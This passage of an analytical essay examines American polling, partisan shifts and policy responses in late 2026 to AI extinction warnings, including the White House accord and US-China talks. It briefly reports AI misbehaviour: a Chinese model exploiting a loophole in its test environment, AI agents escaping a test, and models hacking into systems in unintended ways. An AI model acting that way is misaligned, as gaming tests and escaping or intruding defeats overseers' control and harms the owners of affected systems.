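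People also wanted both AI safety and American competitiveness, goals that may conflict. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% put safety above staying at the forefront of innovation and 14% put innovation first, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Respondents to the CBS poll wanted the United States to slow down but also to stay ahead of China. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

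### Whether September changed anyone's mind

Quinnipiac asked one identical question before and after the alarm, which is the best way to measure its effect. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that in mid-March, 55% of 1,397 adults said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In late September the figure was 53%, a two-point change that could easily be chance. The large increase therefore came before the September warnings. But the question was about daily life, and a person could become more afraid of extinction while still finding AI useful at work.

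There is no equally good comparison for extinction itself. In October 2025, a YouGov survey asked 1,770 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said it was somewhat or very likely. SmarterArticles cites Politico's 63% as evidence that this belief "rose on cue" in September. But Politico's figure counts people who see at least a moderate risk, and someone can see a moderate risk without thinking destruction is likely, so the figure could be higher even if nobody had changed their mind.

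Differences between earlier polls show that such comparisons can prove little. In Jain's poll of voters in May and June 2026, 27% called extinction likely, about half YouGov's figure from seven months earlier. Public fear of AI almost certainly didn't halve in that time, so most of the difference must come from the wording and who the pollsters asked.

Voters wanted slower AI development long before Coxon's thread. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes an August 2023 poll in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development meant to keep ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in February and March that majorities across the political spectrum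 thought the government had done too little about AI.

September's polls seem mostly to have recorded what people already thought, when editors had a reason to put it on the front page. The coverage may still have mattered, because politicians notice headlines and four polls in a month were harder to miss than the 2023 poll.

### How much AI mattered to voters

Voters can give an issue more weight without changing their opinion of it. Before the alarm, only 6% of voters in Jain's poll put AI among their two most important issues. In early October, concern about prices reached a new high, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026). Of the 1,057 registered voters Gallup surveyed between 1 and 19 October, half called the economy extremely important to their vote, half said the same about healthcare, and 47% about the war in Iran, according to UA.News' *Gallup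 names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*.

The day before the midterm elections of 3 November, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported on an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI as voter concerns. This fits the earlier prediction that talk of extinction would not mobilise many voters. But AI's share could have doubled, for example from 6% to 12%, and still been far below inflation's. That would be a large gain for campaigners.

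SmarterArticles goes further, saying that "nothing happened" in response to the warnings. Its most striking evidence is a February march of about 300 people past AI companies' offices in London, which the organisers called the largest protest ever specifically about AI safety. But Coxon resigned more than six months after the march, so it can't show how people responded to the warning.

Data centres were probably the AI issue that mattered most in local races. Quinnipiac found in March that 65% of Americans opposed building one in their own community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. EconoTimes mentions a later poll in which 72% were opposed. People who block a local data centre to protect the water supply may slow AI a little, even if they have never thought about extinction.

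### Whether AI became a party issue

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same question since 2021. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the percentage in each party who are more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life:

| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
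| 2024 | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

Pew conducted the latest survey in June, so Democrats had become the more worried party before the September alarm. Since 2023, concern had risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but had barely changed among moderates in either party.

Liberals and conservatives have also diverged on extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. This 19-point rise among liberals is almost the same as the 18-point rise that Pew had already found among liberal Democrats by June. The two polls asked different questions, but the similarity suggests that much of the change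 came before Coxon's thread.

The most likely cause is the change of president. Joe Biden was in office in 2023, and Trump has since made American leadership in AI one of his main aims. Many people judge a policy partly by who is promoting it. Conservatives might instead have come to associate a campaign message with the left, but then their concern about extinction should have fallen too.

By late September, Democrats and Republicans differed more in how strongly they felt about AI than in what they wanted. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. CBS also found that views didn't follow party lines closely. But in a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

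Trump's voters, whom a Republican president has most reason to listen to, were almost evenly divided on pausing AI development. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that in Politico's poll, 44% of them supported a pause and 40% wanted development to continue. Among Kamala Harris's voters, the figures were 58% and 28%. The Ukrainian news site Irtafax adds that nearly half of Trump's voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

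Neither party is yet strongly identified with the issue. Pointer reports that 23% of people trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Sanders and Bannon are also allied on AI, which would be hard to imagine on most partisan issues. AI is therefore less partisan than climate change, but it has become more partisan over the past three years.

### Attempts to slow AI down

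| Response in 2026 | Date | Main aim | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Announced 3 September | Ban superintelligence | None unless Congress passes it |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | September | Reduce shared risks | No limit on development |
| White House accord | 29 September | Company self-regulation | Voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force | Early October | Keep the American lead | Coordinates existing agencies |
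| Anthropic's training delay | 30 November | Improve security and alignment | Voluntary |

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, five days before Coxon resigned, so his thread can't have prompted it. They formally unveiled it on 23 September. Besides banning superintelligence, it would pause development of the most advanced models, with penalties modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. A federal bill of this kind is new, although the Future of Life Institute had called for much the same ban a year earlier. Britain also has a bill to ban superintelligence.

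The American bill had little chance of passing that autumn. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said on 13 September that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety, though he accepted the need for "guardrails". Pointer wrote in October that none of the AI bills was likely to advance soon, because Congress was in recess before the elections.

The White House chose a voluntary agreement instead. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system.

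Outside audits and board oversight could make a real difference if companies do them well. However, the accord adds no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord mentions possible future laws, and that Amodei called it "a start" while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a solution. The accord continued Trump's voluntary approach from June, but companies would now check themselves instead of showing new models to the government.

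OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. That was a costly decision for a company competing with Anthropic, but by mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis (November 2026) ranked it second in the world in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

Governments outside the United States also responded. Irtafax reports that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen backed a more cautious approach to the strongest models and announced talks with the leading companies. In September, China published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. A Bloomberg columnist in Mint notes that it describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether this could escape human control. As a third version, the framework continued earlier policy, and officials had probably written most of it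 before Coxon resigned.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Mint columnist doubts that the channel will prevent much, because countries can use it only after something has gone wrong. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, China declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line. But a working channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack.

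Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026). The new channel is a small practical step, but neither country has accepted a limit on building AI.

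In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) announced the most direct slowdown. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

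In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. A small effect makes sense when Anthropic's competitors can keep training and its own smaller-scale research continues. If several companies had waited together, the delay might have postponed these capabilities much longer.

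### Old race policy and new words

Trump quickly rejected the warnings. When a reporter asked on 11 September whether he had concerns about extinction, he said he had none, but worried that the country would be "put in a very bad position" if it didn't win in AI. Two days later, Chen reports, he blamed "very negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. He later called fears of extinction a hoax. His position was consistent with his administration's 2025 action plan, which had already set out to win the AI race.

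On 29 September, the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) reports that the new term temporarily has the existing legal definition of AI. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress.

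The order could make campaigning harder, although changing a word neither speeds up research nor pays for it. When officials use "super intelligence" for an ordinary chatbot, a call to ban superintelligence can sound like a call to ban every kind of AI. Campaigners who want to reach American voters may need to say which systems they mean.

On 19 September, a week after Amodei's essay, Trump first spoke of creating a special force for AI. He announced the Super Intelligence Force in early October. Its task is to coordinate the federal government so that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It is also meant to deal with consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and companies. Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the government's personnel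 office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

Trump created the force soon after a public alarm and made staying ahead its purpose, which looks like the response critics of public warnings would expect. But he had wanted to stay ahead for years, and all four of the force's leaders already held other government posts. Gulf News mentions no budget for it. The force may give race policy more weight in disputes between departments, but it also gives safety groups an official body to approach.

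At the White House, people who had asked for caution also talked about winning. Amodei, who had called for a slowdown 17 days earlier, told reporters that by working together "we can win safely". Perhaps he had to talk that way to get this president to listen. A Chinese official reading his words would learn that even the most prominent American advocate of slowing down expects his country to win.

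China's public reaction was largely to that part of the message. On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" over AI. According to the Mint columnist, Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei's condition makes that easy to believe, because a slowdown designed to preserve the American lead would protect Americans' position as well as everyone's safety. In RAND's race game, mutual caution lasts only if each side prefers it to speeding up, and a side has much less reason to accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place.

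The *Global Times* presents the views the Chinese government wants foreigners to hear, so its article is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. It does show that Chinese critics of the American debate could accept that AI is dangerous while objecting to the race as Washington described it. Xin Qiang of Fudan University, an expert quoted in the article, warned that if safety came second to containing China, it would be harder to agree on common rules.

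Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, came closer to the reaction that critics of warnings fear. He had heard that American AI was becoming dangerous and concluded that China was behind. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, he said that American developers may perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers can't, and that Chinese developers might have to go faster until they "could also feel the risks".

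This remark is one of the few public examples of an influential person treating news of AI's dangers as a reason to go faster. But Xu also asked for a balance between development and managing risk. Huawei is China's main supplier of the computers needed to train advanced models, so faster development suits its business whatever the dangers. Xu said on the same occasion that Huawei couldn't make enough AI equipment to meet demand in China, so wanting to speed up would not be enough for China to do it.

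Chinese developers may face these risks even without catching up. The Mint columnist reports that Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its test environment, and that DeepSeek's founder co-wrote a paper calling the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy". China's regulators were already drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents. Xu's remark was a businessman's opinion, and there is no sign that it changed the government's plans.

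By early December, there was also no sign that the alarm had produced a new American law on superintelligence or a large new federal budget for the race. On the day of the accord, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The alarm evidently hadn't ended investors' interest, though the company had been raising enormous sums long before Coxon resigned.

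### What else could explain the reaction

On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). A minister who took AI more seriously that week might have been thinking of the proof or the resignation. If someone decided to race in September, the proof would have been at least as good a reason as a warning from Coxon, who wanted AI companies to slow down.

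The coming elections gave American politicians a reason to talk about AI. Data centres were already an issue in major races, and opposition candidates could attack the president for promoting a technology that most voters distrusted. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But the elections don't explain why people were worried. Politico's survey also covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, so most of its respondents had no vote in the American elections. Irtafax reports that support for a pause ranged from 45% to 51% across the six countries.

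The Democrats' victory in November could still affect AI. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that investors worried the victory would slow data centre construction. Electricity bills would be at least as much a cause of any such slowdown as the September warnings.

Basu reports that in its leaked prospectus, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while telling investors that its technology might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This revived the old suspicion that warnings are advertising. In Politico's poll, 26% of people thought AI leaders warned of extinction to make their products seem more powerful, while about half thought the leaders believed what they said. But companies selling shares also have a legal reason to list serious risks, because investors may sue over dangers the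 company hid.

Coxon is a more credible witness than the companies because he did not stand to gain from a higher valuation. He told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, and that staff had to stay for six before they received any shares. He could have wanted attention or found the work unbearable for other reasons, but he also weakened his own case by admitting that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He was worried about what the company would do as the pressure increased.

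The effects of the warnings are hardest to separate from those of the intrusions, because each made the other more believable. A forecast that AI might escape human control is easier to believe a few weeks after AI agents have escaped from a test. In July and August, before Coxon had said anything, researchers found that the Hugging Face story made catastrophe seem plausible to focus groups.

The White House accord reflects the intrusions most clearly. It tells companies to make sure their models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine links this provision to the incidents Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. The accord doesn't adopt Amodei's proposal to limit the pace of development, and Trump dismissed the idea of extinction throughout. He seems to have acted on the incidents that had already happened but rejected Coxon and Amodei's warnings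 about what AI systems might do.

Coxon similarly wrote in his thread that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made it more realistic for American companies to agree on a slower pace. The attack happened weeks before he resigned, but the heads of four competing companies publicly backed a slower pace only in the week after his thread. The attack may have given them a reason to support a slowdown, and the public argument may have given them an opportunity to say so.
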